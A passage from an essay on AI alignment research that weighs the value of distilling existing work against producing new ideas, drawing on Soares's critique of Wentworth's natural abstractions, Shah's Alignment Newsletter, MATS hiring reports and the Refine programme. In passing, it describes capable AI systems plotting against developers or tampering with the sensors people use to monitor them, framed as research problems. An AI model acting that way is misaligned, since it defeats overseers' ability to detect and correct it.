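The reviewers predicted that most of the work would lie in the finite case, and Wentworth conceded that their instincts might have been better than his, because that case had proved harder than he expected. With his collaborator David Lorell, he has since concentrated on what they call natural latents. A natural latent is a summary of a system that meets two conditions. Once you know the summary, learning about one part of the system gives you no more information about the others, and you can still work out the summary if one part is missing. Wentworth and Lorell have tried to prove results that hold even when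 these conditions are met only approximately, which addresses the complaint about infinite limits more directly than anything in the 2023 theory. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether AI systems learn concepts of this kind.

### Alice, Bob and the alien

Soares published his own review of Wentworth's work soon after the other one. He had independently developed the same hope that superintelligent systems and people would turn out to share some concepts, and he had studied Wentworth's work because he wanted it to succeed.

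Soares's clearest finding is about another of Wentworth's claims, that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent. A market doesn't trade in circles until it has lost everything, but according to Wentworth it will sometimes turn down a certain gain. Soares reduced this to a market of two people. An alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers the same deal with the roles swapped, and Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off.

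Soares replied that two capable people wouldn't miss this. If Bob can pay Alice, he can take the first deal, hand her $2 and leave both of them $1 ahead. If they can't pay each other at the time, they can sign a contract before they know which of them the alien will favour. A market of capable traders would therefore accept the gains, and the example gives no reason to prefer markets to agents as a model.

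Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. But Soares had already made the same objection several times in abstract terms without getting it across, and succeeded only after working out the example with two people. He argued that the community was short of this kind of distillation, in which somebody works on a grand claim until it becomes a case small enough to check, even though he is one of the strongest critics of the research that distillers would be explaining.

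Soares had less success with natural abstractions. He questioned Wentworth persistently about the theory during a journey of about 36 hours, and they also talked online. Soares tested a theorem about redundant information by building examples, and learned that it holds only for infinitely many variables. He then found a case in which finite systems don't get closer to the infinite answer as they grow. He objected that the world has only finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain why "window" is a natural concept. He didn't doubt that the theorem was true, though, and thought somebody could probably repair it. After about a year he gave up on a proper review and published what he had, calling it poorly organised and undigested.

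This was part of the mathematics that Wentworth had spent two months writing up before his call for distillers. His own explanation didn't settle the finite case, which Soares and the three reviewers each identified as a serious problem. An outsider who doesn't share the author's intuitions seems more likely to see such a problem, but may need a lot of time to do so, as Soares did.

### When is explaining worth the risk?

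The arithmetic depends on how often an explainer catches the flaws. With invented numbers, suppose an explanation takes 150 hours to write and has 100 readers. If the idea is sound, it saves each reader 5 hours, or 500 in total. If the idea is unsound, each reader loses 10 hours pursuing it, or 1,000 in total. Let *p* be the probability that the idea is sound. An explainer who never notices a flaw does more good than harm when

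500*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 150

This simplifies to 1,500*p* > 1,150, so *p* has to be above about 0.77. For much of alignment, few people would be that confident.

Now suppose the explainer catches 80% of flaws, and each warning saves a reader 5 hours they would have spent on the idea. If the idea is certain to be unsound, warnings save readers 400 hours on average and missed flaws waste 200. The net saving of 200 hours exceeds the 150 spent writing. If the idea is certain to be sound, readers save 500 hours. The explanation is therefore worth writing whatever the value of *p*.

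| Share of flaws the explainer catches | How likely the idea has to be sound |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | Any probability will do |

An explainer who catches a quarter of flaws is only slightly better than one who catches none. Most of the benefit comes from raising that share from half to four-fifths.

In this example a warning is worth as much as a sound explanation, so only the chance that readers end up correctly informed matters. If that chance is below two-thirds, each reader loses more time on average than they save, and a popular explanation does more damage than an obscure one. If the chance is 90%, the explanation needs about 43 readers to make up for the 150 hours. Too few readers may have limited the natural abstractions review. The review did the checking well, but fewer people were interested in the subject by then.

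If checking an idea carefully enough to catch 80% of flaws adds 100 hours of work, explaining it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 17% chance of being sound, so some very doubtful ideas still qualify. Explainers can also mistakenly warn people off a sound idea. If this happened one time in five, and readers lost only the hours that a good explanation would have saved them, the explainer in the table's last row would still do more good than harm, however likely the idea was to be sound. The loss would be much larger if alignment turned out to need the rejected idea.

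The calculation also leaves out what readers would have done without the explanation. If a hundred people already believe a flawed idea, one more uncritical account does little extra harm, while a warning could do a lot of good. If hardly anyone has heard of the idea, an uncritical account could make it popular. So a distiller who isn't confident of catching flaws should be most careful with obscure, exciting work. This conflicts somewhat with the case for explaining neglected papers, since those are also the papers that the fewest people have checked.

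### Who catches flaws, and how

Nobody has measured how many flaws explainers catch, so we can't say where real explainers fall in the table. But the explainers in the cases above worked in different ways. Soares found the error about markets by reducing the claim to its smallest example. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the overstatement about small summaries by writing down exactly what the theorem states, and learned of the failed proof by asking the author. A distiller can write a clear and attractive introduction without doing any of these things.

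It is much easier to judge whether an explanation is clear than whether it is correct. In a reply to *How to get people to produce more great exposition?*, Wentworth argued that great expositors should be unusually easy for funders to identify, because their work is public and even people who know less about the subject can follow it. This is reasonable if funders want clarity, but a reader who couldn't follow the original probably can't tell whether the explainer missed a flaw in it. A commenter on *Call For Distillers* recommended sitting with a member of the intended audience while they read a draft and think aloud. This would help find confusing passages, but it would seldom reveal that a clear passage is false.

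Approval from the original author also has limits. *Gathering thoughts on Distillation* outlines a scheme in which someone flags a long post or rambling discussion, other people summarise it, and the original authors mark whether each summary represents their views well. This would catch misreadings but not errors in the idea itself, since people will happily approve an accurate summary of their own mistaken idea. Wentworth's project update, for example, would presumably have had its author's approval. A more useful part of the scheme is that several people can summarise the same material. If two careful summaries disagree, either one of them is wrong or the original is ambiguous, and either is a reason to look again.

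Newcomers to a field are often the ones with time to write explanations. A forum user called grant suggests that a newcomer can write a useful distillation if a senior researcher checks it for errors, which takes far less time than writing one. A quick check should catch the newcomer's misunderstandings but is less likely to catch a flaw in the original work. Soares spent many hours with Wentworth's theorem before he was sure what was wrong with it. One LessWrong reader, looking back on the wave of distillation projects that followed Wentworth's post, called some results great and many others "kinda meh". They thought it was reasonable to write an explanation to learn a subject, but that good explanations became harder to find because so many beginners had done it.

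Shah responded by including an opinion from someone who hadn't done the work. Authors write about ideas they think are important, so he expected their papers to be too positive, and he thought an outsider's opinion helps less involved readers judge how much a result matters. He thought these opinions were probably the most important feature of his newsletter. For the same reason, he worried that nobody was giving a fresh view of his own posts. An opinion can also start a cascade, but readers can see that it is one person's judgement, which isn't clear from a summary that leaves out the doubts.

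There are flaws that none of these methods can expose. Checking the proofs of the power-seeking theorems would not expose the weak inference from the theorems to real AI systems, and researchers needed experiments to find the limits of sparse autoencoders. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that Wentworth's theorems don't establish that different minds share concepts, but someone would have to examine real AI systems to find out whether they do.

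## Does explaining old work take effort from new research?

Chan, Lang and Jenner found the gaps in Wentworth's theory partly because they could write the proofs he had left out. People who can do that can usually do research of their own, so the explanations most likely to catch flaws may also take the most effort from new research. Olah and Carter's claim about skill implies that good explanations in general also need people who could be doing new research.

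One commenter on Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* thought that a relatively large group of people want to become alignment researchers but wouldn't be good enough to do very effective research, and that many of them might do more good as distillers or teachers. If so, explaining old work takes almost no effort away from new research.

Suppose a month of a leading researcher's time is worth 10 spent on research and 8 spent on explaining, while a newcomer's month is worth 1 and 4. The field gives up 10 to get 8 if the researcher explains, but only 1 to get 4 if the newcomer does. The newcomer should therefore do the explaining, even though the researcher is twice as good at it. But if Olah and Carter are right, the newcomer's explanations are worth close to nothing, and the field gives up 10 for every month of useful explaining. A few explanations would still be worth more than the research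 they displace, as Thurston's notes on three-dimensional manifolds probably were.

### Who has the skills?

grant, the forum user who suggested that senior researchers check newcomers' explanations, thinks the two jobs need very similar skills. Most people who could become good distillers therefore become good researchers instead, for reasons such as status and impact. Another commenter on Wentworth's post described how the status problem might work. They had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, crediting the original author, and were confident that most lay readers would prefer their version. But they feared that academics would see such work as something between plagiarism and laziness, which would be a serious risk for a student hoping to build a career.

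A commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition?* described three ways explainers fail. Those who get the subject wrong write popular but misleading texts. Those who misjudge their readers write texts that experts admire but beginners can't follow. Those who can't hold a reader's interest write good but boring textbooks. The commenter considered judging readers and holding their interest to be general skills, but thought explainers who have them still need the humility to accept corrections from experts.

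That would open the job to people outside research. A translator of AI safety texts into Russian told Wentworth that their partner was considering applying for a grant to write easy introductions to the subject. The partner had run a social media group with about 20,000 subscribers for seven years, and an hour of her time would take almost nothing from alignment research. Somebody else warned that simplifying might lose important nuance, and wanted another person to check the work. If a leading researcher spends a tenth of a month checking the newcomer in the example above, the research given up rises from 1 to 2, still only half the explanation's value.

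Authors don't always want to put in even that much effort. Wentworth ranked the parts of his work that he wanted people to explain, but declined to offer prizes for them because he didn't want the overhead. He thought other people were well placed to do it, since everyone except him was the intended audience.

### What the Alignment Newsletter cost

Rohin Shah's newsletter began as a way to save researchers' time. At a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where he was a PhD student, someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah was already looking for new papers himself, so he volunteered to do it for everybody. He made the newsletter public a little under two months later, in April 2018.

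In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah estimated that he had spent 700–800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. He would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. The other 300–400 hours were comparable to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. The newsletter did take time from his research, but only about half as much as the total suggests.

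At first he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter took only 4–5 extra hours a week. A year later he knew the field better and was less inclined to read so much, and the newsletter took 8–10. If this is typical, explaining takes more extra time as the explainer gets better at it.

Shah said in a comment on the *One Year Retrospective* that he could decide whether to include an item in roughly five minutes, and that the slow part was reading and summarising. This suggests that an expert could choose the papers and other people could summarise them. Shah was doubtful at first, because he would have to coordinate the writers and maintain quality, but he advertised for contributors in August 2019. By late September there were eight active summarisers, with the option of being paid, and a formal application process for new ones, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes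 the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

Shah thought this worked. The newsletter, which had slipped to once a fortnight that summer, became weekly again. He spent less time on it, and training people was even easier than he had expected. But by April 2021 more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally, so he was producing most of the content himself. He chose not to keep recruiting because the newsletter was becoming one about his own views.

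His experience supports the idea that people with less expertise can write useful summaries, at least if an expert selects and trains them. It is weaker evidence about whether they can write explanations that transform an idea, which is the kind Olah and Carter had in mind.

### Was the newsletter worth it?

The newsletter had 889 subscribers by April 2019. Shah thought that even if most technical safety researchers and people working on AI strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100–200 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. Four belonged to the existential risk community, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, three were students, three were other people interested in the subject, and two were involved with AI startups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the risk, and he couldn't easily identify the other five. Four in 25 would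 be about 140 of the 889 subscribers, which fits his estimate, although the sample is small.

To account for the rest, one reader estimated from a survey of effective altruists that about 1,000 of them were considering a career in AI safety. Shah would have guessed 100–200, but acknowledged that there might be a large group he had never met. If the reader was right, much of the newsletter's value may have come from preparing people who had not yet joined the field.

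The newsletter didn't have to save working researchers much time to make up for Shah's extra hours. If 100–200 of them read every issue, each needed to save only 1.5–4 hours a year, or about two to five minutes a week, after subtracting the time they spent reading it. An hour of Shah's time may have been worth more than an hour of the average reader's, but even twice that saving would be only four to ten minutes a week.

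Shah was nevertheless unsure that the newsletter justified the time he spent on it. He believed that most of its value came from getting researchers to follow work outside their own subfield, but thought it entirely possible that this wasn't happening at all. In that case, the newsletter would have benefited only the reputations of the field, CHAI and himself, which he said wouldn't be enough. His best guess was that it was worthwhile, mainly because enough people in the field had thanked him. He saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood what readers were getting from it.

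Some who replied were much more certain. One said they didn't know how they would find all the new papers if the newsletter disappeared. But people who comment on a newsletter's anniversary post are probably its keenest readers.

Two years later the newsletter had nearly three times as many subscribers, and Shah was just as unsure about its effect.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
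| Share who opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Number who opened it | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | About 4% |
| Number who clicked on a link | About 90–130 | About 100 |

The number of people opening an issue doubled, but the number who clicked through to a paper or post hardly changed. This may mean that most of the new subscribers had only a casual interest. Shah's alternative explanation was that his summaries had become more like lessons, explaining jargon and adding examples, so readers had less need of the originals. He also covered fewer articles, and chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned that the newsletter no longer gave as good an overview of the field.

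### Why explainers stop

Shah produced 145 issues of the *Alignment Newsletter* in its first three years and 28 in the next 15 months. By May 2022 he was a researcher at DeepMind, and the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers, according to its EA Forum page. In issue 172 he apologised for a long gap, saying he had been very busy and, realistically, also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but couldn't commit to a weekly schedule. Issue 173 is the last one listed in *Alignment Newsletter*, and its audio version came out on 21 July 2022, according to *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

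The following year, somebody on an alignment forum suggested that part-time staff could curate a replacement without Shah's level of competence. Another person disagreed, saying that summarising papers well takes very rare skills and that having interesting opinions about them is even harder.

A weekly summary of the top posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum also paused after about eight months. *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* explains that its writer had become a research manager at Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that supported the project, and that the organisation planned to hire someone else to run it. Distill, the online journal that published *Research Debt*, began a hiatus in July 2021, with a warning that it might last indefinitely.

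Shah and the writer of the forum summaries both fit grant's prediction, since they explained well enough to attract readers and had research jobs by the end. Mark Xu followed much the same path, writing up other researchers' ideas before doing technical research. These few cases may exaggerate how often explainers leave, because those who carry on don't publish farewell posts. Rob Miles, for example, was still recording the newsletter's audio version when Shah stopped writing it.

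If good explainers do tend to leave, the field has to keep training new ones. That may be worthwhile if explaining has made the ones who leave better researchers. But someone has to maintain textbooks and newsletters, and the person best able to do it will usually have been offered a better job.

### The distillations of 2022

Attempts to recruit beginners soon followed Wentworth's call in April 2022. The organisers of the AI Safety Distillation Contest asked students to submit entries within three weeks. In September, another group started the six-week course described in *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*. It was for people who had finished an introductory course in AI safety or knew as much already. Participants worked in groups of three or four with a facilitator, and the organisers wanted three to five groups for the trial, or at most 20 people.

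Participants were to spend two weeks deciding what makes a distillation useful, three weeks mainly writing one, and a final week reviewing how it had gone. The organisers admitted that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant called distillation their "Plan B" if a career in research engineering didn't work out, so there was at least one person of the kind the commenter had imagined.

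The results disappointed some readers. One of them, who later called many of these distillations "kinda meh," had begun to flinch at the word in a title. They pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, but contests and training exercises mostly produce distillations by people who then move on to something else.

Another person replied to *How to get people to produce more great exposition?* that most of the distillation they had seen, including a fair amount of their own, helped the writer learn but was "completely useless for most other people". Wentworth agreed that his call had taken little effort to write and was worth writing, but hadn't dealt with the main bottleneck to good distillations. These are impressions, and nobody in these discussions had rated a sample of the distillations.

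Most of the burden fell on readers, since the beginners gave up little research. If 200 people each spend 15 minutes on a weak explanation before giving up, they lose 50 hours in total, possibly more than the author spent writing it. Many weak explanations also add to the noise that Olah and Carter wanted distillers to reduce. Beginners could avoid most of this by labelling their work as practice or showing it only to their teachers.

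The episode is therefore a reason not to publish everything that people write in order to learn. It is also evidence against expecting newcomers to explain alignment research well after a few weeks of practice. But it is weak evidence against digesting existing ideas, because the best distillations were apparently very good, and it doesn't show what the same newcomers could have done with several years of paid work explaining research.

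*How to get people to produce more great exposition?* compares writing explanations with writing proofs, and the comparison suggests that newcomers could get much better at explaining. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs, but they can reliably learn to write good ones from an undergraduate course or a few textbooks. Students also write terrible explanations, but no course yet reliably teaches them to write good ones. If someone developed one, newcomers' explanations would be more useful and would take no more effort from research than they do now.

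### How to tell whether an explanation helps

Shah's figures show that subscriber numbers are a poor measure of whether readers have learned anything. The use of a textbook should be easier to measure. For the AI Safety Atlas, one of the introductions people recommended to Roman Malov, a useful figure would be the number of courses that assign it and assign it again the following year. Organisers could also give some students a chapter and others the original papers, then see which group better understands a new paper on the subject. Citations would be a poorer guide, because researchers tend to cite the original result rather than the textbook they learned it from.

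Like a newsletter, a textbook about current AI systems also takes ongoing work. Somebody has to revise it when the systems change, and by the second or third edition that person may have as little to learn from the work as Shah did after his first year.

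## Does the field lack new ideas?

Time spent on explainers instead of research is a bigger loss if the field badly needs new ideas. Soares and Wentworth both think too few people are working on alignment's hardest problems. But the organisations that hire alignment researchers have mostly asked for people who can test the ideas they already have.

### Plans that leave out the hard part

In his 2022 survey of research proposals, Soares asked whether each one would survive the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities start to generalise much further than its alignment does. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that developers could ask a system whether it was plotting against them. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to specify than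 an arrangement of carbon atoms, because it depends on what listeners understand and which omissions would mislead them. In his view, the proposal therefore assumed that somebody had already solved the easier problem of aiming a system at a simple goal.

Another proposal, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists might get very good at decoding what the animals see, then find their tools inadequate when one species invents language and starts doing abstract mathematics. To keep up, the second system would have to be highly capable itself, and developers would need a reason to trust it.

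Soares thought other plans tried to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler, for example, hoped people could use many limited AI services instead of one general system. Soares counted only a few lines of work as the kind he wanted, including Wentworth's natural abstractions and some theory supported by his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also endorsed interpretability, but thought most people doing it were not ambitious enough.

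Soares expected natural abstractions to fail, but he still wanted more work of that kind. He wrote that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas like it, he would start to think the odds were good. If each agenda had a 2% chance of success, five independent agendas would give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred would give about 87%. But if all hundred rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, the chance can't exceed 50%. A field in this position gains more from a new approach that avoids the shared assumption than from another version of an old one.

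Most of the survey consists of imagined conversations. Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways, and he had shown the dialogues to only a few of the people concerned. His verdicts also depend on his prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities outpace its alignment. If alignment keeps up, some of the plans he rejected may address the real problem. It will be hard to find out in advance, because he doesn't expect today's systems to provide much more evidence.

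He was also slightly surprised by how many research directions had some bearing on the hard problem. He complained that most of the field's working hours went elsewhere, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". He was describing a shortage of people working on certain ideas at least as much as a shortage of ideas.

### Why researchers might choose easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth tried to explain how this could happen by comparing alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

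In his first explanation, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Although it is very hard to measure whether Bob's work makes humanity safer, anybody can see that he has produced something.

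Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. Each year, 40% of the people working on hard problems continue, compared with 80% of those working on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter more.

In this example, 47 people have also stopped working on hard problems, and many of them will know why some approach fails. If they leave without writing that down, the next 50 will have to rediscover it. Wentworth wanted to recruit people who wouldn't get stuck, but a record of how people like Alice got stuck would help those recruits too.

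Wentworth thought AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagined a chief executive who wants to win the race to build general AI and consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The executive can loosely interpret the other as saying that racing is sometimes good, so he makes that view company policy.

His second explanation is that researchers turn away from hard problems and then justify doing so. In his example, Carol is studying ELK and notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they no longer show when something is wrong. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without the sensors, sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier. Then she finds a justification, perhaps that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem.

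Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, whatever their qualifications (he has only an undergraduate degree himself). He had found that physicists who understood the hard problems tended to see ways to approach them. He blamed the shortage of such people mainly on recruiting through university effective altruism clubs, which attracted fairly typical science and engineering students. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field wouldn't draw them towards easy problems. His model was ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where many participants seemed to him to be making progress, though he gave no examples of their results.

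Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems. He said that answering every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages, linked to arguments elsewhere and apologised for being unfair. His explanations for why researchers choose the wrong problems can't show that they do. As he acknowledged, selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. The story about Carol has a similar weakness, because someone with a good reason to choose an easier problem would look just like someone who had flinched from a harder one and then found an excuse.

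### Replies to Wentworth

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but thought "blanket dismissals" of mainstream alignment research were silly. He defended research on debate, and thought demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. He also believed mathematical theory was neglected and might be crucial, but accepted that it might come too late or never deliver. He thought antagonising other researchers would make it harder to win support for the theory.

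He also gave sparse autoencoders as an example of exciting mainstream work. They lost much of their appeal the following year, but only because mainstream researchers tested them. This fits a comment by Adam Shai that Gietelink Oldenziel quoted with approval. Shai said that people who disagree with the mainstream should demonstrate their point or do the work better, because it is easy to fool yourself with a beautiful idea you never have to use.

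Another reply accepted that mainstream research was valuable but pointed out that theory was far more neglected, so an extra researcher would do more good there. This is a better argument for new conceptual work than Wentworth's, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the field wasting its time.

Other readers doubted Wentworth's explanation and remedy. One asked whether people really flinch from hard problems, since researchers get credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another was sceptical of recruiting physicists, and cited the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had mostly applied techniques from his old field when he worked on safety at OpenAI. The commenter admitted that this was only one case, and Aaronson isn't a physicist.

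### What employers asked for

If the field were short of ideas, we might expect organisations to look for people who have them. Staff at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and others for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). They divided researchers into three types. Connectors develop new approaches by linking theory and experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

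| Where people would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the large companies had a backlog of experiments to run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations existed to pursue their founder's idea and had little use for someone with a different one. One of the report's authors said in a comment that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors 2–3% of the new staff. But MATS received many applications from people who hoped to be Connectors. When asked whether their organisation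 could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The author agreed that the report had deliberately said little about founding new organisations. The interviews are good evidence that existing agendas have too few people to run their experiments, but they don't show whether those agendas are sound, since an organisation founded on a mistaken idea would need staff just as badly.

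MATS's response to the interviews also partly supports Wentworth. It decided to favour Iterators, partly because they are relatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs, whereas Connectors take a long time to develop and produce little in the meantime. Funders also said they would rather see more proposals in a few established directions than many speculative new agendas. These decisions are reasonable, but they reward visible progress much as Wentworth described seven months later.

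In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the MATS report, one person wanted to give far more money to talented newcomers who would tackle the core difficulties independently, even at the expense of existing research. Another guessed that only 100–1,000 people worldwide had jobs studying the inner workings of machine-learning models. With so few researchers, some important questions may not have been studied yet. The second commenter expected the most useful research to start when somebody tried something simple and got a surprising result. If so, running more experiments is also a way to find new ideas.

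MATS Research conducted another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations still preferred Iterators, but they most lacked senior people who could supervise others, so they turned away promising juniors. They also said they needed research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would do more of the everyday experimental work. The 2024 interviewees hadn't agreed about future needs. The new report is a summary of impressions, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, its author said MATS hadn't formally checked.

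At about the same time, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the obvious people to recruit. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) finds that experienced professionals are now arriving, based on 25 interviews, 18 of them with such professionals trying to enter the field. They could relieve the shortage of managers, though someone who has managed engineers elsewhere may not know which alignment questions matter.

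Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise, tractable questions and judging which directions matter. This work falls somewhere between having a new idea and explaining an old one. Soares did something similar when he reduced Wentworth's claim about markets to an example with two people and an alien.

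### An attempt to produce new agendas

Between August and October 2022, Adam Shimi ran Refine, a programme for producing conceptual researchers with radically new agendas. He worked at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first group. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he explained that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution to him, and that difficult discoveries usually come from combining evidence from many different approaches. But most training programmes assigned newcomers to established researchers, who passed on their assumptions about the problem, and newcomers who worked alone got almost no feedback.

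Refine therefore had a single general mentor, Shimi, instead of specialists. Five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas. They discussed with Shimi what each idea assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no good way to take an idea further, they wrote it up and started another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, agreed to evaluate at least some of the results.

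Shimi assessed the programme a few weeks after it ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Shimi counted none of the five as a success. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

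A later commenter thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly, because few participants would produce a new direction even in a well-run programme. If each participant had a one in ten chance of success, a group of five would produce no successes 59% of the time, and it would take 29 participants to have a 95% chance of at least one. A few weeks is also a short time to judge a research career. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, went on to help organise the conference that Wentworth held up as a model.

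Shimi thought recruitment was part of what went wrong. He had advertised mainly on effective altruist and rationalist websites, so the applicants were rather alike, and he thought he should have pushed harder for people who could generate their own ideas, tolerate independent research and correct their mistakes. Before the programme, he had called it a misconception that a conceptual researcher needs to know all the previous literature. Afterwards, he thought participants should have digested more existing work at the start, through a broad tour of the state of the art and exercises in finding holes in existing accounts of alignment. He would then have spent less of his mentoring connecting their ideas to the problem.

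He also came to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new directions, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment. He had his own plan for studying that question, so he ended Refine to focus on it.

### Why don't researchers add up?

In 2023 Soares argued that adding researchers doesn't speed up alignment work the way adding bricklayers speeds up building a wall. He thought that talented people who arrive with their own vision usually start a separate line of work and do little to speed up anyone else's.

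Newcomers may start their own agendas because no existing one looks likely to work, which would suggest that the field lacks ideas, or because nobody has explained the existing ones well enough to join, which would suggest that it needs digestion. We can test these explanations by looking at what people do once they understand an agenda. Soares studied Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions closely but still doubted it and didn't join him, so in this case better understanding didn't lead two researchers to combine their work.

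Other evidence suggests that the field needs to digest the ideas it has. One of Wentworth's defenders said that several researchers already partly agree on obstacles that would defeat most current approaches, and have explained them to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who mostly go on to do work that the obstacles defeat. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that researchers in those areas understand the objections very well, but the commenter didn't believe him. If the commenter is right, the field has failed to absorb arguments it already has. MIRI, which was looking for new foundations, may also have neglected existing work. A researcher MIRI had once supported thought that it had made important progress, but that hubris had led it to engage too little with earlier research.

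When a reader asked Wentworth whether he would rather someone helped with his agenda or started a new one, he chose the new one, but only if the person understood the problem and the constraints on a solution. He thought almost all randomly generated ideas would violate known constraints. Suppose a solution has to meet ten constraints, and an uninformed idea has an even chance of meeting each. About one such idea in 1,000 will meet all ten. If someone understands eight of the constraints and proposes only ideas that meet them, one idea in four will meet all ten. If this is roughly right, a good explanation of the constraints would produce more useful ideas than recruiting many more people to guess.

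Researchers disagree about how many of the current agendas are new. One person who looked at a list of them thought that basically all were at least five years old, while Leech's impression was that the agendas had changed completely in five years. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new, which makes it hard to say whether the field lacks new ideas. The first person treated ELK as a later version of Christiano's earlier work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, though somebody else might call it a new agenda.

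Soares's complaint also fits theorists better than experimenters. According to the MATS report, each of the interviewees' agendas could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and money. Experimenters' work can add up because they share methods and can use one another's results. Soares would presumably reply that this helps little if they are working on the wrong problem.

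In 2026, a month-long seminar called AFFINE tried to produce new ways of framing alignment by having people teach one another. Its 30 participants used an app to list the topics they could explain, and learned more from each other than from the mentors. The organisers believe that teaching a subject pushes people to reorganise how they think about it, much as Olah and Carter argued. On average, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and said they were still in touch with about seven others a month later. Neither figure measures whether anyone found a better framing. A more informative test would be whether any of them are building on one another's ideas in a few years.

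## Does AI that can explain and do research change which is scarcer?

In almost every case so far, people did the explaining and the research. By 2026, AI systems were doing some of both, which has led to two opposite predictions.

One possibility is that AI makes existing ideas easier to digest. If a language model can explain any paper on request, readers don't have to wait for somebody to write a good introduction. The model can also adapt the explanation to the reader, as Thurston did in person when he explained the same proof to topologists and analysts. New ideas would then be scarcer than digestion, because anyone could quickly understand the existing ones.

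The second is that digestion becomes the limit. If AI systems produce ideas and results faster than people can judge them, unexamined work accumulates, even if much of it is good. This is Weitzman's argument about the capacity to process ideas, applied to a much larger stock of ideas.

Both predictions could be right because they concern different parts of digestion. The first is about understanding what a paper claims, and the second is about deciding whether to believe it. AI could make papers easy to understand while leaving it as hard as before to decide whether to believe them.

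### Explanations on request

An explanation that takes almost no effort to write can be worth writing for a single reader, but only if it is usually right. In the earlier example, readers lost more time than they saved if they had less than a two-thirds chance of ending up correctly informed, so it matters how often models misrepresent what they explain.

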